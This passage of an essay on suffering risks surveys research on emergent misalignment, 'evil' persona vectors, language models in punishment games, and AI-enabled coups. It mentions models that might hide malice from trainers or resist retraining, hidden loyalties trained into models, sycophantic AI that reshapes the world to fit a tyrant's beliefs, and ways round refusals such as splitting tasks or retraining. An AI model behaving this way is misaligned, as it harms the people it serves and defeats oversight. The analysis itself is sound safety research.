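A comparison model trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did one trained on the same flawed code when users had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. So the flawed code alone can't explain the result. It seems to matter that the assistant in the examples was secretly harming the person it was supposed to help. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests did what users asked but didn't show the same broad hostility.

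In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting sequences, without the instruction. This copy also gave misaligned answers, most often when the researchers worded the question like the training examples. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, became misaligned as well, so the effect doesn't come only from the safety training that companies add at the end.

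Other teams produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and reckless suggestions for extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. Betley and colleagues also cite work on models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The effect was generally stronger in larger models.

Advice to kill a husband is cruel, but the model only produced text and doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as "non-goal-directed". Most of GPT-4o's answers after the training were not misaligned, and misaligned answers became more common when they had to look like computer code, as in the training data. A desire for others to suffer wouldn't depend on the format of the answer. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful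 behaviours* that the failure comes from a particular kind of training and hasn't developed spontaneously in commercial chatbots.

### Finding the "evil" inside a model

In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied what changes inside a model when it becomes misaligned. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, among others, and this feature became active in response to questions unrelated to code. According to Betley and colleagues, the OpenAI team also found that at least 75% of the training examples had to be insecure code to cause misalignment, and that further training on a smaller number of harmless examples noticeably reduced the misalignment.

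In the same year, researchers working with Anthropic extracted "persona vectors" for traits such as being evil, flattering users or making things up. Each vector was the difference between a model's internal activity when it was instructed to show the trait and its activity when it was instructed not to. Adding the "evil" vector to the model's activity made its answers more malicious, and subtracting it made them less malicious.

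PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* reports that suppressing the trait after training worked but made the model less capable. The researchers also tried adding the vector during training. If the vector already supplies the malice that bad examples would otherwise teach, training should change the model less in that direction, and the researchers can remove the vector afterwards.

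These experiments show that language models contain something like a malicious character, which training can strengthen or weaken. They also suggest that the sceptic was wrong to treat a cruel goal as one among countless unrelated possibilities, since ordinary bad training data may easily make a language model malicious. But "evil" is much broader than sadism and could include any villain who lies and manipulates for money. The experiments didn't test whether the character would give anything up to see someone suffer.

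Some results come closer to this because they concern choices. *The Pain Axis* (2026) found a direction in models' internal activity that separated text about pain from similar text about other things, and used it to push the models towards a pain-like state. In normal conditions, the larger models almost never chose options that harmed the user. When the researchers pushed them in the pain direction, they chose harmful options far more often than when pushed equally hard in a random direction. They did so even when they gained nothing, and they chose a harmful deletion over a harmless one.

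A person who did this for no benefit would look spiteful or sadistic. However, the models also chose to delete their own weights, the numbers that define a model, which suggests a more general problem. The paper concludes that the pain direction mainly disrupts the avoidance of harm. In one model with 32 billion parameters, accuracy on factual questions hardly changed (69% compared with 68.5%), so confusion alone doesn't explain the choices. The researchers had to interfere with the model to induce these harmful acts.

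Without such interference, models tend to disfavor harm. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave models writing tasks and told them that the work would have a harmful consequence. Judges preferred this work to work written for an ordinary competition in only 40.5% of comparisons, and in 29.9% for grant abstracts, where 50% would mean no difference. If the models had valued harm, we would expect them to write better when their work would cause it. However, the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the result may be weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

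Current models also seem less likely than people to see malice in others. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had models judge a docter who reports a colleague for fraudulent billing. Google's Gemma 4 and four current Claude models all rated the doctor's wish to harm the colleague lower than people did. In a similar story, between 8.5 and 16.3% of people's explanations mentioned a wish to hurt or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. Measurements of Gemma's internal activity matched its low ratings, so it didn't appear to be hiding a harsher judgment.

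When Wu and Shi added a grudge to the story, between 55% and 93% of Gemma's explanations mentioned malice. The model can evidently represent malice and refer to it when the context calls for it. But the study concerns how models explain someone else's behaviour, and how often a model mentions malice in those explanations doesn't establish whether it would want to harm anyone itself.

### Language models in punishment games

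Several studies have had language models play the kind of punishment games that economists use with people. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an observer watches one player divide 30 points between himself and someone else. The observer has 10 points and can give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The study compared 4,068 participants simulated by four language models with 1,159 adults.

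The models punished much more than people did. The odds of punishing were 11.7 times the human odds for o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished in 30% of cases, o3-mini would punish in about 83% and DeepSeek-R1 in about 95%. The models also made little distinction between degrees of unfairness, since their punishment jumped as soon as the division went from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as punishing became more expensive.

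A ruler who took everything from anyone who kept one point too many would be frightening, but the models' willingness to give up points is weak evidence of how much they want to punish. Points may be worth nothing to a language model, even though giving up 9 out of 10 would be a sacrifice for a person. The models also rated their own emotions, giving very negative ratings after unfair divisions, and being asked for these ratings made them punish more. We would expect this equally if the models were angry or if they were continuing a story about an angry person. The four models are now old, and the two reasoning models were closer to people in how they responded to the number of points they had to give up, so newer models may behave differently.

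Secret punishment is a better test of motive, as it was in Crockett and colleagues' experiment with people. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) used language models to simulate people who could punish an unfair player in public or in private. The simulated people punished 16 percentage points less often in private. The paper attributes that drop to concern for reputation, and treats it as a prediction about people that researchers still have to check. The model presumably has no reputation of its own to protect, even when it plays a person who cares about theirs.

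In another game, from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model and its partner decide at the same time whether to share. The model then learns that it shared and its partner didn't, and it can give up 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's. The prompt mentions no later round, so the model can't gain from punishing within the game. That rules out one selfish motive, but a model might still punish because most stories and experiments it has read end with the cheat being punished.

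*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that models often recall how such games go. Teo ran versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 through the public goods game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had used to find antisocial punishment. People contribute less over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and the models didn't turn selfish in the last round even when the prompt identified it. Teo concludes that they retrieve a standard way of playing this kind of game without working out the consequences. The paper is a working draft by an independent researcher, and the models were small compared with today's leading systems.

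### Would cruel dispositions last?

The experiments so far suggest that malice in language models is easy to create and fairly easy to remove. A small amount of harmless training reduced emergent misalignment in the OpenAI experiments. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that these models also describe themselves differently after corrective training. A disposition that depends this much on recent training and the format of a question hardly counts as a preference by Taylor's definition.

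These models weren't trying to keep their dispositions, though. Macé and colleagues expect preferences to be harder to change than other behaviour, because an agent with a goal has a reason to protect it. A model that can plan long-term might learn to hide its malice from its trainers, and corrective training would then teach it to hide better. Tests on current models can't settle whether this would happen. Taylor acknowledges that researchers can't simulate a conflict between two powerful AI systems realistically enough to check whether their measurements would predict what happens in a real one, and may never be able to.

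Partly because of this uncertainty, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which used to concentrate on conflict, now also studies how sadism, spite and punitiveness arise outside conflict. If an AI system did escape human control, the center would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious. The center's researchers Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, hope to learn how to steer a model away from malicious characters even when its overseers are too weak to catch every fault. This aim is more modest than making an AI system share human values, and it might be achievable even if that fails.

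Even if cruel values were very rare among AI systems, the risk would differ from the one for people, because developers usually train one model and run many copies of it. Suppose a trained model had one chance in a thousand of valuing suffering. If a hundred separately trained models each controlled a part of the universe, the chance that at least one valued suffering would be about 10%, as with the hundred human rulers. If all hundred were copies of one model, the chance would fall to one in a thousand, but if the model did value suffering, every part of the universe would have a cruel ruler.

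## What could a cruel minority do with AI that obeys it?

An AI with no cruel values could still cause great suffering by obeying someone who has them. An intent-aligned system tries to do what whoever controls it wants. Many safety researchers aim for this because a powerful system that pursued some other goal might kill everyone. But an AI aligned with Stalin "probably won't usher in utopia", as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts it. Althaus and colleagues suspect that the very worst futures would come from cruel people using obedient AI rather than from AI that nobody controls.

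This affects the second premise of the argument about rarity, that values shape the long-run future only through the power of the agents who hold them. The premise may well be true, but it is reassuring only if a few people can't do much without many others' help.

### What tyrants have needed

A state that wants to watch, imprison and torture people on a large scale has always needed a large staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as a large network of informers. Staff can refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power from Gorbachev in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A ruler can often find enough people who will obey, as most of the men in Nazi Germany's Reserve Police Battalion 101 did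 when ordered to shoot Jewish civilians. But he has to pay them and worry about what they think of him, which he wouldn't have to do if AI systems could do the guarding, spying and fighting.

Inflicting suffering could also take far fewer resources. A prison for human beings needs land, food and buildings, whereas a prison for digital minds would need only computers and electricity. Suppose a digital mind used 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. The world now uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and 1% of that would run ten billion such minds. One per cent of the Sun's output would run about 2 × 10²³, so a ruler with 1% of the output of about fifty such stars could run 10²⁵, the number of unhappy individuals in Althaus and Gloor's example. Nobody knows whether digital minds could feel anything, or whether they could run this efficiently.

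Past tyrants also died, and their successors often changed course. Within a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, the new Soviet leaders announced an amnesty that freed more than a million Gulag prisoners, mostly people with short sentences. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and Egyptians went back to the others after he died. Althaus and colleagues think that radical life extension, or a digital copy of a ruler's brain, could let him rule indefinitely. His regime might also outlast him. Lukas Finnveden and colleagues argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI systems could keep many error-checked copies of an institution's goals and go on enforcing them long after its founders died.

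### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how a few people might use AI to take over even an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally, leaving nobody in the chain of command to refuse an illegal order. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later buys. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them like a huge expert staff to plan a takeover and design weapons.

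In each case the plotters need access to AI more than popular support, so the values of a few executives, officials or hackers might matter more than those of millions of voters. Ruthless people may be somewhat more likely than others to seek such positions. Althaus and colleagues add that most fanatics who gained power did so through coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did. But they don't think the next plotters will necessarily be fanatics, because AI might make a coup possible with little bloodshed. That would attract people who would never have ordered a massacre, so fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt one. Althaus and colleagues are more worried about what fanatics and malevolent people would do after winning.

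They also see reasons for optimism. The leading AI companies are mostly American, and it looks nearly impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up by themselves. Dogma makes research harder, as when the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". But a regime that can't build an advanced model might steal one, and a company's location offers little protection if its country stops being a democracy.

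### AI that refuses

The obvious answer is to build AI systems that refuse, as the KGB unit did. Developers have begun writing this into their published rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have needed in the past, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic makes the request. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rule out using the company's models for genocide, torture, persecution or mass surveillance.

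A model won't necessarily follow the rules it is given. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, tested what happened when people delegated tasks in which cheating paid, such as reporting die rolls, to language models or to other people. The models were far more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. General reminders about ethics reduced this less than an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating. Misreporting a die roll is far less serious than torture, which models are much more likely to refuse to help with, and the models tested are no longer current. But the study suggests that we can't assume an AI assistant will refuse where a person would.

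A cruel minority could also get around a refusal by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces. A model that would always refuse to build a torture chamber might write scheduling software for one if the request didn't reveal its purpose. People can be deceived this way too, but a prison guard would almost certainly notice what happens in the prison.

Further training can remove a model's refusals, as it did in some of the models that Betley and colleagues tested, so refusals may not stop someone who has a copy of a model and can retrain it. Rules like these therefore protect the public from ordinary users, and perhaps from a company's own executives if enough colleagues are watching the training. They give much less protection against a government that has seized the company.

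Developers could try to make a model resist retraining, but that would be dangerous if its values were wrong. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may decline openly, as a conscientious objector, but should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape correction by its legitimate overseers. A model may not be able to reliably tell legitimate overseers from usurpers, particularly if the usurpers control everything it reads.

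Some people would prefer to align AI with moral principles rather than anyone's wishes. Althaus and colleagues think this could help if reasonable people choose the principles, but fanatics might choose those in *Mein Kampf*.

### Would a cruel ruler who knew more change his mind?

Some researchers have proposed aligning AI not with a person's present wishes but with the wishes they would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. If cruelty rests on mistakes, such a system might turn even a tyrant into a decent ruler. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay held a similar view. These readers thought that under the right conditions a global dictator would work out what makes the future valuable and then try to bring it about.

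Many retributive wishes probably rest on mistakes. Some are mistakes about guilt. Most of the prisoners at S-21 had never spied for anyone, so a leader who only wanted to punish spies would have had to release them once he knew the facts. Others are mistakes about religion or history. A man who builds a hell because he thinks God wants his help is mistaken if God doesn't exist, and most theologians would say he is mistaken even if God does.

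A more sweeping argument is that nobody deserves to suffer. Free-will sceptics say that people's actions result from genes, upbringing and circumstances they didn't choose, so no one is responsible in the way retribution requires. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene adds an evolutionary explanation of why we feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Humans who got angry at cheats deterred cheating, so we would have this feeling whether or not it was correct, which makes it poor evidence that anyone deserves to suffer. A retributivist can reply that evolution also explains why parents love their children, and learning this gives parents no reason to stop.

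Experiments give limited support to the idea that such arguments change people. Azim Shariff and colleagues (2014) found that participants who read a passage rejecting free will recommended a shorter prison sentence for a fictional killer. But when Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined well over a hundred experiments designed to weaken belief in free will, they found only a small effect on the belief and no good evidence of a change in behavior. Reading a few paragraphs is a poor substitute for years of reflection with a brilliant adviser, so these results can't settle what a ruler would do.

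Sapolsky rejects free will altogether, yet he opened a book with a vivid fantasy of torturing Hitler. His case suggests that learning more may leave the urge in place and change only whether someone thinks he should act on it. That would be enough to prevent an s-risk, as long as the person cares about being right.

Althaus and colleagues doubt that fanatics care about this. They think that many fanatics most deeply want their existing beliefs vindicated, and that a fanatic who became more like the person he wished to be would become more devout, not more open-minded. They imagine the leader of a theocracy who gets superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of torturing and executing people. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to persuade him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. An AI acting in his interests might instead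 spare him that pain by reshaping the world to fit his beliefs. They also suggest that a sycophantic system might build a hell without being told to, because its user expected to find one next to paradise.

The man in the example is extreme, but reluctance to revise beliefs is common. Althaus and colleagues cite research in which around 20% of people in Western countries did not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. About 30% of Americans say they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. In the World Values Survey, more than half of Iranians and over 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right in such conflicts. Most of these people don't want to torture anyone. But reflection can't be expected to remove a cruel belief from someone who has decided in advance that no evidence will count against it.

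Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons for doubt that apply to everyone, not just fanatics. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong, and people may use AI advisers in the same way. People may also find their more reflective selves alien and ignore what those selves recommend. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought might not persuade them today, just as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would not have seen the importance of online privacy.

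They also dispute that people would end up agreeing if they reflected for long enough. Two walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. On this view, people now agree about so much partly because they have hardly begun to reflect. More reflection could therefore make a kind person cruel as well as a cruel person kind, though it is hard to think of many people who became sadists by thinking carefully about ethics.

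Sadism may be the hardest cruel value to correct through reflection, because a man who enjoys others' pain need not be mistaken about anything. He may know that his victims are innocent and that they suffer as he hopes. Many such people might wish to be rid of the trait, but one who is content with it has no false belief or unwanted desire to correct. A ruler with complete power can also decline to reflect, and if he locks in his values first, the conclusions he would have reached will have no effect.

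### A small share that lasts

Most of the scenarios above involve one person or group controlling everything. Althaus and colleagues think that fanaticism is more likely to disappear than to conquer the world, but they take seriously an outcome in between, in which fanatics permanently keep a small part of the universe. They cite forecasters on the website Metaculus, who give a 74% chance that several powers, rather than one, will dominate after transformative AI. The forecast doesn't cover whether any of those powers would be cruel. The three states they consider clearly fanatical produce about 0.5% of the world's output, so these states would reach even a 1% share only if they doubled their current one or new fanatics joined them.

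Once established, such a regime might be hard to remove. Internal protest didn't bring down Stalin, Mao, the Nazis or the Khmer Rouge, and AI surveillance would make such protest even harder. Outside powers might be able to intervene but unwilling to accept the losses. The United States joined the Second World War only after Japan attacked it. North Korea's economy is worth only about $30 billion, yet its weapons deter much richer countries. If space settlement favours defenders, a weak regime in its own star system could be just as safe. People might also object to interfering in another culture, or doubt that the digital minds suffering there could feel anything.

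Leaving a cruel regime alone would therefore let it cause suffering for as long as it lasted. But trying to make sure that fanatics end up with nothing could start a war, which might do more harm than the regime. Althaus and colleagues also warn against such absolutism.

### Paying people not to cause suffering

If force is too dangerous, the majority could offer the minority something it wants more than cruelty. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges between people with different moral views that leave both feeling that the world is better or that they have better met their obligations. A vegetarian might promise to give to a friend's favourite charity if the friend stops eating meat. Paying a sadist to leave his prisoners alone is a one-sided version, since only the payer acts for moral reasons.

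The majority could perhaps get a cruel ruler to stop making people suffer by giving him a small share of its resources. Suppose he controls 1% of all resources and spends a tenth of them, or 0.1% of the total, on making people suffer. Suppose also that this satisfies him as much as spending three times as much on monuments would. To be equally satisfied without the suffering, he needs 0.3% of all resources for monuments. He already has 0.1%, so the majority has to give him another 0.2%. The majority owns the other 99% and might give ten times as much if it had to.

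Technology could make such deals easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to enforce contracts that neither side can break, and to find bargains that people would have missed. It might also find what they call hybrid goods, which satisfy two moral views with the same resources. For example, characters that scream convincingly but feel nothing might satisfy a ruler who enjoys the spectacle, but not one who wants the guilty to feel pain.

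Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values may do better on average by agreeing to divide resources than by fighting for all of them, and that people who want to reduce suffering could benefit. If a cruel faction has a 1% chance of winning total control, the others could offer it a guaranteed 2% of all resources on the condition that it makes no one suffer. A faction that mostly wants wealth and status should accept. But a faction that wants suffering above all will prefer to fight, because resources it can't use to cause suffering are worth nothing to it.

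This is why Althaus and colleagues expect trade to fail with many fanatics. No arrangement can satisfy both Nazis and the Jews they want to destroy. Fanatics may also see compromise as a betrayal of sacred values, and the essay cites research in which attempts to bargain over such values backfired. But values may be less sacred than their holders claim. The Mormon Church considered polygamy a divine institution until the US government put intense pressure on it, and in 1890 its president announced that God wanted the practice to end. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this story to argue that outward pressure shapes beliefs. It also suggests that some fanatics might decide their values allow a compromise if the offer were good enough.

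Paying people not to be cruel can encourage extortion. If the majority pays anyone who would otherwise torture, people with no interest in torture can gain by pretending to want it or by making themselves want it. In principle, the majority should pay only those who would have caused the suffering anyway, but telling them apart from blackmailers would require knowing their motives, which blackmailers would have every reason to hide.

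Trade also requires a partner with something to offer. Moorhouse and MacAskill call concentrated power a blocker to trade, because when only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the right moral view. The problem is worst under a single cruel ruler, because people who care about his prisoners have nothing left to offer him.

### When would the suffering outweigh the good?

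A small cruel share of the universe might do less harm than the rest does good, or more. A simple equation shows what the answer depends on. A minority holds a share *s* of all resources and spends a fraction *f* of them on causing suffering. Everyone else spends a fraction *g* of their resources on good lives. Suppose that the suffering one unit of resources can produce outweighs the good that *r* units can produce. The two balance when

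*s · f · r* = (1 − *s*) · *g*.

If the minority has 1% and both groups spend 10%, *r* is 99. The suffering then outweighs the good only for someone who thinks a unit spent on suffering does more than 99 times as much harm as a unit spent on good lives does good. If everyone else spends only 1% on good lives, *r* falls to 9.9. The table gives the break-even *r* for other invented numbers.

| Spending on suffering (*f*) and on good lives (*g*) | Minority has 0.1% | Minority has 1% | Minority has 10% |
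|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 1%, *g* = 10% | 9,990 | 990 | 90 |
| *f* = 10%, *g* = 10% | 999 | 99 | 9 |
| *f* = 10%, *g* = 1% | 99.9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| *f* = 50%, *g* = 1% | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |

The result depends as much on how people spend their resources as on how many of them are cruel. A sadist with ordinary selfish tastes might spend 1% on his victims and the rest on himself, whereas a fanatic who thinks no punishment is severe enough might spend half. The value of *g* is just as uncertain. It should include more than altruistic spending, because people who spend money on themselves usually live well as a result. But people might use the rest of the universe for things that make nobody happy, such as monuments, weapons or land that its owners never visit.

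The equation leaves out suffering that is a by-product of other activities, which would count against the majority. It also ignores the good that the minority does, but this makes little difference. If a fanatical regime controlling 1% of resources used a tenth of its share on a hell and another tenth on a paradise for believers, and everyone else used a tenth of theirs on good lives, *r* would rise only from 99 to 100.

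The same equation works if *s* is the probability that a cruel group controls everything and 1 − *s* the probability that others do. If *s* is 1% and *f* and *g* are both 10%, expected suffering and expected good balance when *r* is 99, or 9.9 if the others spend only 1% on good lives. Stephen Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, puts the chance that a totalitarian regime will rule the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. If every such regime were cruel, *r* would have to be about 30,000, or 3,000 if the others spend only 1% on good lives. A 10% chance that a cruel minority will keep 1% of the universe amounts to an expected share of 0.1%, so *r* would have to be 999 or 99.9 for the same two levels of spending.

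A cruel minority with a lasting 1% share would cause as much suffering on average as one with a 1% chance of total control, but the possible futures are very different. With the lasting share, some people certainly suffer, but the majority can try to buy their freedom. With the chance of total control, there will most likely be no deliberate suffering, but if there is, it will be a hundred times larger and nobody will be able to pay to stop it. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes would fear the second case more. The equation also leaves out the limit on the value of good things that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, which would make a small amount of suffering matter far more.

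### How large is *r*?

The value of *r* depends on how much pain or pleasure a given amount of resources can produce, and on how much the pain matters compared with the pleasure. In 2012 Carl Shulman suggested stating this in physical terms. According to *Hedonium*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, he coined "hedonium" for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and "dolorium" for resources arranged to produce as much pain as possible. *r* is then the number of units of energy that would have to go into hedonium to make up for one unit that went into dolorium. Someone who thinks it would take a hundred times as much energy has an *r* of 100.

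Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argues that pain and pleasure are probably about equally efficient. Animals seem to feel intense pain more easily than intense pleasure, but evolution may explain this. An animal can lose all its future offspring in one minute with a predator, while no minute of eating or mating gains it nearly as much. A designer who wasn't bound by evolution could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains, or more so.

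Knutsson objects that this counts only the energy needed to run the hardware. Hardware and software that produce pain might take fewer resources to create, or be easier to create, than the kind that produce pleasure. If pain took a tenth of the resources overall, someone who gave pain and pleasure equal moral weight would still have an *r* of 10. But a retributive ruler would have no use for dolorium. He would want particular wrongdoers to suffer, probably in minds much like the ones they had in life, which is a far less efficient way to produce pain. By the same reasoning, few people would fill their galaxies with hedonium.

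People disagree even more about moral weight than about the resources needed to produce pain and pleasure. A classical utilitarian who accepts Shulman's estimate would put *r* at about 1, so a 1% minority would do more harm than the majority does good only in extreme cases, for instance if the minority spends everything on suffering and the majority spends less than about 1% on good lives. MacAskill's range has bads counting four to ten times as much as goods. A 1% minority that spends 10% on suffering just outweighs a majority that spends 1% on good lives if bads count ten times as much, but not if they count four times as much. If pain also took a tenth of the resources to produce that pleasure does, *r* would be between 40 and 100, and a 1% minority could roughly offset a majority that spent the same fraction on good lives.

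Some suffering-focused views have no finite *r*. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether the best pleasure is as intense as the worst suffering. It mentions the Epicurean view that the complete absence of pain is already the limit of pleasure. If that is right, happiness has no positive value that could offset agony, and any deliberate suffering makes the balance negative, however small the minority that causes it. Most people would reject this, since they think a happy life is worth more than an empty universe. But many would also refuse a day of the worst torture in return for a hundred days of the greatest happiness, so their own *r* may be higher than they would guess.

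Anthony DiGiovanni raised these questions in his 2021 reply to an essay by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who had argued that preventing human extinction is good in expectation. Their case depended partly on the hope that people who shape the future will want good things more often than bad ones. DiGiovanni disputed both their ethical premises and their predictions about future civilisations. He also suggested that good futures may be more fragile than bad ones, because many things have to be right at once for a life to go well, and one severe and lasting pain can ruin it. A failed attempt at utopia might therefore produce little of value, while a failed attempt at a hell could still cause a great deal of suffering, which would raise *r*.

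He argued that the value of preventing extinction is not robustly positive, because it changes with assumptions that reasonable people dispute. He did not conclude that extinction would be better, but he thought that reducing s-risks or improving the course of civilisation was more promising. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a later critique, includes retributivism among the things that could change the value of the future. It was written for an exercise, and the side it would argue was agreed beforehand, so the choice of side is no evidence and the arguments need weighing on their merits. The table above supports a fair reply to the critique. With modest values of *r*, a cruel minority has to be large, or the majority rather wasteful, before its victims' suffering outweighs everyone else's good lives.
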